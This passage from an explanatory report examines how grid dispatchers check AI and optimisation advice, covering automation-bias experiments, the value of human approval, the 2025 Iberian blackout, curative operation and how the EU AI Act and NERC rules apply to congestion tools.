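Three of the eight took part in a second round. The researchers chose two who had done very well in the first round and one who had done less well, to see whether familiarity with the tool affected the results. They gave the three a few broader tasks to carry out in their own way and recorded them doing so. The participants then rated the tool's usability and their own workload.

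| Measure | Score out of 100 | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between dispatchers | 99.3 | 3 |

The trust score reflects moderately positive attitudes. The dispatchers had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but they expected AI to help with their work. They disagreed about how much they needed to know about the way AI reached its results.

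These are good results for a new tool, and testing every user is unusual. But the usability and workload scores come from only three people, and a workload score of zero suggests that the test tasks were easy, but not that a congested evening would be. More importantly, **the test included no poor recommendation**, so it shows that dispatchers can find, read and compare the plans, but not whether they would catch a bad one. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest including poorer advice in further tests. They also note that people with little trust in the software and plenty of time would probably check it more, so results might differ on a stressful shift.

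### Other tests in grid control rooms

A test at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, came closer to showing how people respond to advice they doubt, but it had only one participant. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes the test, in which a power engineer with control-room experience had to fix violations on a simulated grid. The engineer solved each scenario once with and once without ACAT, an early prototype that uses a neural network to recommend actions.

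The engineer often ignored the recommendations. Performance was about the same with and without them, and heart-rate data suggested slightly more mental effort when ACAT was available. In five of the six scenarios, the engineer trusted ACAT less than the written operating procedures.

This distrust may have been justified. ACAT often recommended actions that departed from normal operating practice, and it identified equipment by number, although dispatchers know substations by name. The researchers did not plant errors, so the test cannot show whether the dispatchers were sensibly cautious or unduly distrustful. In two earlier experiments, PNNL compared groups with and without new visual displays, but the aim was to see whether the displays improved decisions.

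No published experiment appears to have given dispatchers deliberately wrong advice. The AI4REALNET project has prepared trials that could do so, but it does not appear to have published results from any 2026 trial with dispatchers. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* describes protocols for measuring workload, trust and user experience through the project's InteractiveAI interface. Other fields have a similar gap. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), which describes an experiment on why experts miss AI's errors, quotes a researcher as saying that the value of human oversight "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

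A good trial would record what each dispatcher planned to do before seeing the advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who monitor drones for cyberattacks, records decisions before and after the advice. Researchers can then measure how often people who are wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who are right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. The rate of agreement alone is a poor measure of how well dispatchers check advice, since a dispatcher who accepts 95% of a tool's plans may be checking all of them carefully or none.

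### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

The most detailed evidence comes from a simulated process-control task. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch trained 56 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's life-support system. When something failed, the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair while keeping the system stable.

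The researchers divided the students into four groups of 14. One group worked without help. The second received a diagnosis from software, and the third received a diagnosis and a list of actions. In the fourth, the software also carried out the actions once the student approved. The researchers told the students that the software was highly reliable but not perfect, and explicitly warned them to check it. It diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong:

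| Help available | Students who got this fault wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Diagnosis | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis and actions carried out after approval | 5 of 14 (36%) |

Of the 42 students with software, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. The differences between the three kinds of software were not significant. In two earlier studies with a similar task, 21% and 75% of participants followed wrong advice, so the rate varies a lot between experiments.

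Eleven of these 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on readings that contradicted the software, while those who missed it moved on at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A log showing that a dispatcher opened the load-flow table before approving a plan would therefore be weak evidence that the dispatcher had checked the plan against it.

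The software was still useful overall. Students with the software correctly diagnosed nearly all the other faults, compared with about 91% for those without it. If students accept 43% of wrong diagnoses and get everything else right, they do better with the software as long as it is wrong less than about one time in five. This assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful, which is rarely true on a power grid.

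Professional experience does not eliminate the problem. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced air traffic controllers a tool that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The tool improved their performance and reduced their workload when it was reliable, but when it was imperfect, they detected one particular conflict better without it. Manzey and colleagues also describe an experiment in which pilots had to respond to ice on their aircraft. Accurate advice helped them, but they did worse with inaccurate advice than with none.

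Dispatchers know their grid far better than the students knew the life-support system, and they often have more time, so their error rate could be much lower than 43%. But the results with pilots and controllers suggest that expertise alone may not protect them.

### When people reject good advice

In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) measured disagreement with good advice by recording how 16 experienced air traffic controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft, then presenting each controller's own solutions back as software advice. The controllers disagreed with their own solutions 25% of the time. They accepted advice more often, and responded faster, when it was their own solution than when it was a colleague's different but safe solution to the same conflict.

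Distrust of machines is only one possible explanation. Westin found that controllers who handled the same conflict on different occasions were consistent in their general approach but not in details such as whether to turn an aircraft left or right. In another test with five controllers, it made no clear difference in the simulation whether they thought the advice came from a person or a machine.

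Rejecting a good plan does little harm if the dispatcher has an equally good one in mind. It matters more when the alternative is expensive redispatch, or when the dispatcher has no alternative and time is short.

Designers could raise acceptance by making software imitate each dispatcher's decision-making style. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that this could support learning and motivation, but Westin warns that such personalisation can increase trust regardless of how well the system performs. Dispatchers might find it harder to catch a wrong plan in a familiar style, so designers should measure whether dispatchers reject more bad plans as well as whether they accept more plans.

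### What a human check is worth

The value of a check depends on how often the advice is bad and how often the dispatcher makes each kind of mistake. For one proposal, it is:

value of check = p(1 − m)H − (1 − p)fR

Here p is the share of proposals that are bad, and m is the share of bad proposals the dispatcher approves. H is the extra cost of carrying out a bad proposal instead of the dispatcher's alternative, and f is the share of good proposals the dispatcher rejects. R is the cost of each rejection of a good proposal. The formula leaves out the dispatcher's time.

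The table shows the net value of checking 1,000 proposals, assuming that a bad plan costs an extra €100,000 and that rejecting a good one costs €3,000 (five hours of redispatch at €600 an hour). The miss rates of 43% and 4.5% come from the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, and the 25% rejection rate comes from Westin's. The 10% rejection rate is an assumption.

| Bad proposals per 1,000 | Misses 43%, rejects 10% of good plans | Misses 4.5%, rejects 10% | Misses 43%, rejects 25% |
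|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +€2,565,000 | +€4,490,000 | +€2,138,000 |
| 10 | +€273,000 | +€658,000 | −€173,000 |
| 1 | −€243,000 | −€204,000 | −€692,000 |

If 50 proposals in 1,000 are bad, even a careless check by the dispatcher is worth having. If only one is bad, the check loses money because the dispatcher rejects about 100 good proposals, and catching almost every error barely helps. If ten are bad, whether the check saves money depends on how often the dispatcher rejects good proposals.

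The possible damage matters just as much. If a bad plan would cost €10 million instead of €100,000, the check is worth its cost in every case in the table. TSOs therefore have good reason to keep human approval for actions that could cause a blackout, even if the software becomes very reliable. They have much less reason to require it for small, reversible adjustments such as charging a battery.

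Different kinds of error need different miss rates (m). A dispatcher may easily spot a plan that ignores maintenance work, but m may be close to 100% when the control room's own data is wrong.

### Several options, explanations and uncertainty

Evaluative AI is supposed to reduce automation bias by giving dispatchers evidence about several plans. The experiments support this only indirectly, because none of them tested a choice between several plans like the one GridOptions offers. In the study of pilots, wrong advice did more harm when the software recommended an action than when it only described the icing. Manzey and colleagues found no such difference between their three kinds of software.

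It is even harder for explanations to help people who overlook information they already have. The students who looked at information that contradicted the software without taking it in might also have overlooked more text or charts. Westin tested a display that showed nine trainee controllers more about how the aircraft in a conflict related to each other. The display improved their understanding but did not change the effect of matching advice to their own style. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude from the ACAT test that transparency may not be enough to build trust, and that developers should also consider improving the recommendations.

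Uncertainty estimates could show dispatchers which plans most need checking. AI4REALNET has worked on methods such as conformal prediction, which uses past errors to put a range around a forecast. If conditions resemble the past, the true value falls within that range a chosen share of the time, for example 90%. LF Energy says uncertainty estimates and explanations are built in throughout AINETUS, but this doesn't show that dispatchers make better decisions with it.

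Such estimates could also make some errors harder to catch. If an estimate's range covers only forecast errors, it may be narrow even when the grid model has a switch in the wrong position. A dispatcher who checks plans carefully only when the range is wide would then approve the flawed plan quickly.

### Practice with failures and without the tool

Seeing the software fail was the most effective remedy in the experiments. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 new students the most automated version of the software. Half saw it make a mistake at the start of the session, and all 88 faced a wrong diagnosis at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen a failure (about 20%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%).

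The early failure affected students' checking for longer than it affected their trust. Their trust dropped sharply, then slowly recovered as the software gave correct diagnoses, but they continued to check about 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure. Seeing 20 correct diagnoses before the final error, rather than five, made no significant difference.

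TSOs could apply this at little cost by including some bad plans in simulator training. The errors should resemble those dispatchers may meet, such as an outdated switch position or a missing maintenance job. The experimental session lasted only a few hours, so trainers would need to find out how often to repeat the exercise. They would also need to watch for dispatchers who start rejecting too many good plans.

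Practice without the tool is meant to prevent loss of skill. When the students in the first experiment went back to working without software, all groups could still diagnose faults. But those whose software had carried out the actions were slightly worse than before at keeping the system stable, while the other two groups with software had improved. This effect was weak and came after two hours with the software, so it does not show what would happen to dispatchers after several years.

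Knowledge at Wharton describes an experiment with about 300 chess players that compared AI signals that a position deserved attention with AI advice on which move to make. An INSEAD Knowledge article on this research warns that although accurate instructions often improve people's decisions at the time, those who get used to them may struggle to decide without them.

A control room could combine both kinds of advice. On quiet days, the tool could flag an expected overload but hide its plans until the dispatcher had prepared one. This would give the dispatcher practice and the TSO a record of what people choose before they see the advice. Koster says TenneT's programme aims not to deskill its dispatchers. Mussi and colleagues call for AI that preserves human skills, but note that real examples of people and AI learning from each other are still rare.

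### Agents that call for help

RTE and its partners used the 2021 competition "with trust" to test whether agents could warn people before failing. The agents ran part of a simulated grid and could send alarms to an imaginary dispatcher. Each alarm had to identify which of three areas the agent predicted would have trouble.

The organisers wanted alarms early enough for a person to study the problem, but not so early that they were vague. An alarm counted only if the agent sent it between 10 and 60 minutes before the grid failed, and 35 minutes was ideal. The scoring worked as follows:

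- **No failure:** 100 points
- **Failure after a valid alarm:** up to 100 points, depending on the timing and the area
- **Failure without a valid alarm:** −200 points

Marot and colleagues print a formula in which the points fall in a straight line as the timing gets worse, but their published scores fit a curve:

points = 100 × [1 − ((t − 35) / 25)²] × k

Here t is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure, and k is 1 if the agent named the right area and about 0.67 if it did not. An alarm 20 minutes before a failure therefore earns 64 points with the right area and 43 with the wrong one.

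To discourage agents from sending alarms constantly, the organisers gave each agent an attention budget. Each alarm used 1 unit, and the budget grew by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of 3. Suppose an agent has 1.2 units at 14:00 and sends an alarm about an overload that the agent then clears by itself. It has 0.2 units left and cannot send another alarm for almost 13 hours. If the grid fails at 20:00, the agent scores −200, even if it predicted the failure.

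The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. The winner sent a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of eight. The winner sent fewer alarms, about 0.63 a day compared with 0.78. But the published scores imply that eight of the nine valid alarms named the wrong area. In those cases, a dispatcher would have known that trouble was coming but would probably have started looking in the wrong place. In some cases the timing was partly luck, because the agent would probably have sent another, later alarm if its alarm budget had allowed it.

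The researchers also tested simple alarm rules on two other agents, one that did nothing and one that searched for remedies. A rule that sent an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios for the passive agent, but in only 10 for the active one. Simulating further line losses raised these figures to 21 and 13. The active agent could clear many overloads itself, so the rule wasted alarms on problems that would not cause a failure. As agents improve, their remaining failures may become harder to predict.

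No people took part in the competition, so it does not show whether a dispatcher could have saved the grid after a valid alarm. The attention budget was also only a rough model of how people respond to false alarms. Alarms of this kind remain in use, and AI4REALNET (2026) lists an alarm function among the parts of AINETUS. Sudden faults will be the hardest cases for it. In the competition, the best agents often failed soon after the grid lost a major line, and they sent the alarm only about ten minutes before the grid failed.

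## Which events leave time for a human decision

The faster a problem develops, the less a dispatcher can do after an alarm. In the fastest events, the outcome depends only on the settings that engineers chose beforehand.

| Time available | Typical problem | What responds | Dispatcher's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | Short circuit | Protection relays | None, because engineers set the relays in advance |
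| Seconds | Loss of a large plant, fast voltage rise | Automatic frequency and voltage control, load shedding | Having enough reserves ready beforehand |
| About 2 to 15 minutes | Line overheating after a fault | Switching, batteries, fast changes in plant output | Starting a remedy that is already prepared |
| Up to several hours | Forecast overload | Switching, redispatch, curtailment | Comparing options and choosing |
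| Days to years | Maintenance, known bottlenecks | Outage plans, contracts with plants | Working within what planners decided |

These boundaries are approximate. When frequency falls, reserve plants and batteries respond automatically, and the EU's operating rules give the first of these reserves in continental Europe 30 seconds to respond in full. Dispatchers take no part in that response, but someone has to make sure that the reserves are available. If frequency falls too far, load shedding starts, which automatically disconnects customers.

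### Half an hour of oscillations in Spain

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 involved several of these time scales within half an hour. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European TSOs, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. The panel consisted of 49 experts from TSOs, regulators and regional coordination centres.

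The day of the Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025, was an ordinary sunny spring day. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that wind and solar plants, many of them in the south-west, produced about 70% of Spain's electricity. Only ten conventional plants were helping to control the voltage, fewer than usual. One unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that another unit replaced it overnight, but that in the morning Spain's transmission system operator, Red Eléctrica, checked the grid's security and concluded that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day.

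At 12:03, voltage, frequency and power flows began to swing about once every 1.6 seconds. This first oscillation lasted about five minutes and stayed mostly within Spain and Portugal. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel traced it to the power electronics that connect some generation in southern Spain to the grid. A second oscillation, with one swing about every five seconds, lasted from 12:19 to 12:22. It followed a well-known pattern in which generators in Iberia speed up as those in eastern Europe slow down, and vice versa.

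Nobody can counter individual swings that quickly by hand. Automatic stabilisers at power plants are supposed to do that, but some large Spanish units had none. Dispatchers could change the conditions that let the swings persist, and the French and Spanish TSOs had a common protocol for doing so. Bialek lists four measures:

- reconnecting ten transmission lines
- reducing exports to France by lowering the output of some southern plants
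- disconnecting some shunt reactors, which are coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power
- setting the direct-current link to France to carry a fixed amount of power, whatever happened in the two grids

The panel concluded that the measures damped the oscillations. They also raised the voltage.

A transmission line produces a nearly constant amount of reactive power and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of its current. Suppose a line produces 60 megavars and absorbs 100, a net absorption of 40. If a dispatcher then reconnects an identical line beside it, each line carries half the current and absorbs a quarter as much, or 25 megavars. Together they produce 120 and absorb 50, a surplus of 70. The lines deliver the same power as before, but they now raise the voltage instead of lowering it. Reducing exports has a similar effect, because it lowers the current on lines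 across the country.

Bialek blames these measures more directly than the panel does, writing that they led to plants disconnecting. The panel treats them as one of many factors and notes that the voltage stayed within its operating range afterwards. The timing supports the panel's view. Nearly ten minutes passed between the end of the second oscillation and the start of the final voltage rise, and in that time dispatchers connected shunt reactors that helped steady the voltage. The measures left the grid less room for a further rise, but something else must have started it.

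### From a normal voltage to a blackout

By 12:32, the oscillations had subsided and voltages had settled below 420 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt grid, Power Magazine reports. Over the next 48 seconds, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required these plants to keep reactive power in a fixed ratio to output regardless of voltage, so they also absorbed less reactive power. The voltage rose, and plants began to disconnect to protect their equipment.

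| Time | Event | Lost generation or added demand |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar units lose output, and local grids draw more power | about 525 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, along with the plants behind it | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
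| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | – |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect | – |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects | – |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. The exact order of some events is still uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that not all the recordings were synchronised accurately enough, and that some plant owners had no fault records.

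Load shedding worked as designed but did not help. It is meant for a shortage of generation, but disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. According to Bialek, blocking it would not have prevented the blackout either. The direct-current link kept exporting at its fixed setting while Spain was short of power. Dispatchers had chosen that setting to deal with the oscillations and had no time to change it.

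To stop the cascade, dispatchers had 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the disconnection in Granada, 19 seconds between that disconnection and the one in Badajoz, and about a second after that. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. ENTSO-E finds that dispatchers could not connect the rest in time because manual switching takes too long.

Dispatchers had more time before 12:32 but little sign that they needed to act. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's limit of 435 and also below the 420 that applies elsewhere in Europe. According to pv magazine, dispatchers also could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid required and what generators supplied. Several conventional plants were absorbing less reactive power than they should have. A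 display of that gap might have given dispatchers a reason to connect more reactors or call up another plant while there was still time.

### The panel's causes and recommendations

The panel found no single root cause. In its simplified account, lines were more lightly loaded and voltage control was weak in several ways. Renewable plants did not respond to voltage, conventional plants did not support it effectively, and people had to switch the shunt reactors by hand. Spain also allowed voltages close to the level at which plants may disconnect, and many plants had protection settings that did not follow the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

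The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, according to Power Magazine. A shortage of inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, was not the cause. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's finding that much more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe's grid.

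The recommendations on monitoring would give dispatchers earlier warning. TSOs should monitor their reactive power reserves in real time and set alarms that account for rapid voltage changes. More high-resolution sensors would help them detect oscillations and locate their source.

Other recommendations would take people out of the fastest responses. Generators should adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible, and emergency systems should respond to fast voltage changes as well as to falling frequency. Power Magazine reports that TSOs should control shunt reactors automatically, but Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a more cautious recommendation to analyse the options and consider a common European approach where appropriate. Bialek notes that about half of the shunt reactors in France can already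 connect by themselves when the voltage rises quickly.

The panel recommends that dispatchers hold regular joint drills with distribution companies and power producers to test how quickly everyone responds, and train together in restoring the grid at least every three years. People still had much to do after the collapse. Restoring the Spanish grid took up to 16 hours, and several attempts to restart regions from their own power plants failed.

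### What carries over to congestion

The blackout was a voltage failure and was not started by an overloaded line, so it provides no evidence on whether dispatchers are too slow to deal with ordinary congestion or whether AI advice would have helped.

But reconnecting lines and lowering plant output are also remedies for congestion, and here they reduced line loading but made the high voltage worse. A tool that used only the simplified DC calculation would have shown the first effect and missed the second. UKERC concludes more broadly that TSOs should check established procedures for side effects as the grid changes. This applies equally to automatic controllers, which would carry out a flawed procedure faster.

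Congestion can also turn into a collapse too fast for anyone to stop, so a dispatcher's time to act on an overload ends when the line disconnects. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how an overloaded 220-kilovolt line disconnected and the affected area then lost its two remaining connections to the grid. With too little generation of its own, the area collapsed at once despite load shedding.

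People can still have time to respond usefully to a sudden event. In May 2021, incorrect handling of a switch caused a short circuit at the Rogowiec substation in Poland. *Final report local power grid incident Rogowiec Poland substation 17 May 2021*, published by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, credits quick action by the Polish transmission system operator and help from its neighbours with keeping the grid secure. No customer lost power. Unlike in Spain, the rest of the grid stayed stable long enough for people to act.

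### Curative operation

TSOs can move the boundary between human and automatic decisions by changing how heavily they load the grid. If they rely more on curative actions and less on preventive redispatch, they can accept higher flows but have less time to act after a fault.

Lindner (2026), in *Curative N-1 Security Restoration of Transmission Systems*, distinguishes a line's permanent limit, the loading it can carry indefinitely, from its temporary limit, which is higher but applies only for a set time. Preventive operation keeps the flow below the permanent limit even after a fault, while curative operation allows flow up to the temporary limit until the remedy takes effect.

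Suppose two identical lines share a flow equally. If one fails, the other has to carry everything, so preventive operation allows each line only 50% of its permanent limit. Loading each to 65% would let the pair carry 30% more power, but after a fault the surviving line would be at 130%. In a simple model in which heating depends on the square of the current, the time before that line reaches its maximum temperature is:

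time = τ × ln[(b² − a²) / (b² − 1)]

Here a is the line's loading before the fault and b its loading afterwards, both as fractions of the permanent limit. The time constant τ describes how slowly the metal heats. With τ assumed to be 10 minutes, the results are:

| Loading of each line before the fault | Loading of the surviving line | Time to maximum temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 110% | 14.6 minutes |
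| 65% | 130% | 6.1 minutes |
| 75% | 150% | 3.0 minutes |
| 90% | 180% | 49 seconds |

The German research project InnoSys 2030 assumed that fast curative measures take full effect two minutes after a fault and slow ones after 15 minutes. In this example, the slow measures would be too late in every row. At 130%, a fast measure with a two-minute delay leaves a dispatcher about four minutes to confirm the fault and give the order. At 150%, the dispatcher has one minute, which is enough to approve a plan prepared for exactly this fault but not to compare alternatives. At 180%, even an immediate automatic order would come too late, so the TSO would have to reduce the flow before any fault occurs.

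A person can therefore still make the decision if the TSO gives up some of the extra capacity. To use more of that capacity, the TSO needs automatic controllers, such as the local ones RTE already operates. The dispatcher's decision then comes earlier, when someone has to choose which faults the controller may respond to and check that its remedy will still work in that day's conditions.

Limits on electric current in lines and other equipment caused 85% of Germany's redispatch volume in 2024, and Lindner reports that work in InnoSys 2030 found significantly lower costs with curative operation. But curative action only brings the surviving line back to its permanent limit. The grid may then not withstand a second fault, and dispatchers have to restore N-1 security under pressure.

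When Lindner's optimiser also had to plan for that restoration, redispatch fell only slightly compared with preventive operation, and the calculation became much more complex. The test used an artificial grid, so the result may not hold for Germany, but it suggests that part of the saving from curative operation comes from accepting a weaker grid for a while after the first fault.

### The last time to decide

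For slower problems, a transmission system operator can choose when to decide. RTE's "last time to decide" principle is to wait for better forecasts until just before it would lose an option.

Suppose at noon there is a 40% chance of an overload at 18:00. A gas plant beyond the bottleneck could prevent it, but the plant needs two hours to start, so the dispatcher must decide by 16:00. Starting and running the plant would cost €20,000. Without it, the dispatcher could clear the overload at short notice with batteries and curtailment, for €60,000.

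A new forecast will arrive just before 16:00. There is a 40% chance that it will put the risk of an overload at 85%, and a 60% chance that it will put the risk at 10%. The expected costs are:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start the plant at noon | – | €20,000 |
| Decide at 16:00, and start it only if the risk is 85% | 0.4 × €20,000 + 0.6 × 0.1 × €60,000 | €11,600 |
| Let 16:00 pass and rely on the fast remedy | 0.4 × €60,000 | €24,000 |

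Waiting until 16:00 saves €8,400 compared with deciding at noon. Waiting past 16:00 more than doubles the expected cost, however good the later forecasts are, because the cheaper remedy is no longer available.

The deadline also has to allow for the dispatcher's own work. If checking the software's advice and telephoning the plant takes 20 minutes, the last time to decide is 15:40, and a forecast that arrives at 15:55 comes too late.

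Waiting makes sense only if there is a good fallback. Suppose the fast remedy did not exist and an overload would cost €10 million. Even a 10% risk would then mean an expected loss of €1 million, so the dispatcher should start the plant whatever the new forecast shows. Waiting would save nothing and leave less time to find a replacement if the plant failed to start. Spain had a similar timing problem on the day of the blackout. According to Bialek, an additional plant was told to connect but could not do so before the grid collapsed.

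Jacquemart points out that deciding early also carries risks. TSOs may reserve too much to cover the uncertainty, and a plant booked early may become unavailable. Late decisions require smaller volumes, but a malfunction is more dangerous when little time remains.

RTE secures the large, predictable part of the need early, sometimes as far ahead as the annual plan, then adjusts in smaller steps a week ahead, a day ahead and within the day. If an overload will almost certainly be at least 50 MW but might reach 80 MW, planners can commit to the first 50 MW in advance and leave the other 30 MW to the dispatcher. Automatic systems handle what remains in real time. People then have hours or days to decide on most of the volume, which leaves less for the automatic systems to correct without approval.

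## Who is responsible for a decision made with AI

RTE's researchers wanted dispatchers to make the decisions partly because somebody has to answer for a blackout. Grid law mostly gives that responsibility to the TSO, which answers for the state of its grid whether a dispatcher, a protection relay or a trained agent operated the switch. It is less clear what a dispatcher is responsible for when approving a program's plan, and how much of the cost of a mistake the TSO can recover from the program's developer.

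### What the rules on grid operation require

EU rules for operating transmission grids require each TSO to design, prepare and activate remedial actions, and to keep its monitoring, switching and security-analysis tools available and reliable. The TSO has these duties whether a person or an AI system proposed the action.

The rulebook regulates staff mainly by requiring each TSO to train and certify the employees in charge of real-time operation. Nobody without a certificate may work in the control room unsupervised. The TSO's own representative issues the certificate after a formal assessment. It is valid for up to five years, and the TSO can extend it. The training must cover the control room's systems, which would include an AI tool, but the rulebook does not require a test of whether a dispatcher can recognise bad advice.

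In the United States and much of Canada, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops the reliability standards. These require grid companies to staff real-time positions with dispatchers who have passed NERC's exam and hold its certificate. A company that runs a transmission grid must act, or instruct others to act, to keep its area reliable. It must also make sure that someone assesses real-time conditions at least every 30 minutes, and have a procedure for dealing with poor data and poor analysis in those assessments.

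Under NERC's training standard, a company that adds or changes a real-time task that matters for reliability has six months to verify that its dispatchers can do it. Checking an AI tool's switching plans could well count as a new task. Fines for breaking NERC's standards fall on the company and can exceed $1 million a day for each violation, though NERC can also discipline certified dispatchers for serious misconduct. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations creates no duties.

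### When the AI Act treats a grid tool as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates the tool itself. Most of its demands apply only to high-risk systems. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from an Irish law firm, sets out the conditions in the European Commission's draft guidelines. For a grid tool, all of these must hold:

- The software is an AI system as the Act defines it.
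- Its provider intends it as a safety component.
- The TSO uses it to manage and operate the electricity supply.
- The TSO's government has designated the TSO a critical entity, meaning an organisation that provides an essential service.

GridOptions might not meet the first condition. The Act covers software that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that not every automated decision-making system qualifies. The first version of GridOptions relies on standard optimisation, not learning. A trained agent and an optimiser could propose the same switching plan, but only the agent would clearly fall under the Act.

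The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software intended only to assist users, optimise performance or automate a task has no safety function.

The provider determines a system's intended purpose through its manuals, contracts and advertising. If the provider's terms of service exclude high-risk uses but its sales material promotes them, the European Commission would still treat the system as high-risk. This matters for general-purpose language models, whose makers often advertise them for almost any kind of work.

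### Where a congestion tool falls

The Commission's draft examples for electricity come close to a congestion tool without quite describing one. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site, lists them, and Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* explains which ones count as high-risk:

| Use of AI | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | Yes |
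| Cameras, radar and drones that protect a site | Yes |
| Detecting anomalies for a person to check | No |
| Warning the control centre of a likely outage | No |
| Forecasting demand or imbalances | No |

An outage warning system is the closest match to a program that alerts dispatchers to overloads. The AI Act Service Desk explains that such a system is one precaution among several, that the grid can run safely without it, and that it does not act by itself. A mistaken warning also does not cause an outage. These points apply equally to overload alerts.

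The last of these reasons does not fit a program that proposes switching, because a bad switching plan can cause an outage if the dispatcher carries it out, whereas a false alarm wastes the dispatcher's time. The distinction is also hard to draw for the two anomaly detectors in the table, because the same software could match either description. One of the six safety functions that McCann FitzGerald lists from the draft is detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm, which arguably include an overloaded line sagging towards a tree.

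An advisory congestion tool is probably still not high-risk, as long as the dispatcher can work without it and separate security checks and protection relays remain in place. The Florence School of Regulation interprets the draft as excluding many tools that only support decisions. It also reports a common complaint that the Act's definition is too narrow and excludes important energy uses.

Software that operates switches itself is more likely to count as high-risk than a tool that only gives advice, because its failure could endanger people or property without any human action in between. A transmission system operator (TSO) could also create a high-risk system by accident if it buys an advisory tool and connects it to the switches. This may change the tool's intended purpose and give the TSO the legal duties of a provider.

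None of this is settled. The Commission published its draft guidelines before the new definition became law. The Florence School of Regulation expected the final version by the end of 2026, but even that will not be binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

### What the Act would require, and from when

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules for electricity from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, no TSO has to meet them for any congestion tool. The Act already requires organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI, but it does not oblige them to guarantee any particular level. This requirement is much weaker than the certification dispatchers need under grid law.

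For a high-risk grid tool, the Act will require the following:

- **Human oversight:** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The provider has to design the system so that they can stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The TSO must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
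- **Records:** The system must log events automatically. The provider and the TSO must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- **Accuracy:** The system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and the provider must state how accurate it is in the instructions.
- **Robustness:** The system must cope with errors, faults and inconsistencies, and resist attempts to manipulate it.

The Act gives no figures for accuracy or robustness, so it doesn't specify how often a congestion tool may be wrong. Technical standards may supply some of those figures.

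Six months is a short time to keep records of grid failures, given that the expert panel on the Iberian blackout took more than eight months to publish its final report. Investigators normally secure the main records early, but they may discover only later that a recommendation from the week before the failure mattered, even though it seemed harmless. A TSO would be wise to keep the forecast, the grid model, the options on the dispatcher's screen and the dispatcher's choice for several years.

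The Act requires human oversight but not human approval of every action, so a dispatcher who monitors an automatic controller, understands its limits and can stop it may satisfy the requirement. Picault and Goubet at RTE read the Act as mandating human oversight of AI in power grids and build their assistant for grid studies around that oversight. Their design is sensible, but under the Commission's draft, an assistant that only runs studies would probably not be high-risk, so the Act's oversight rules would not apply to it.

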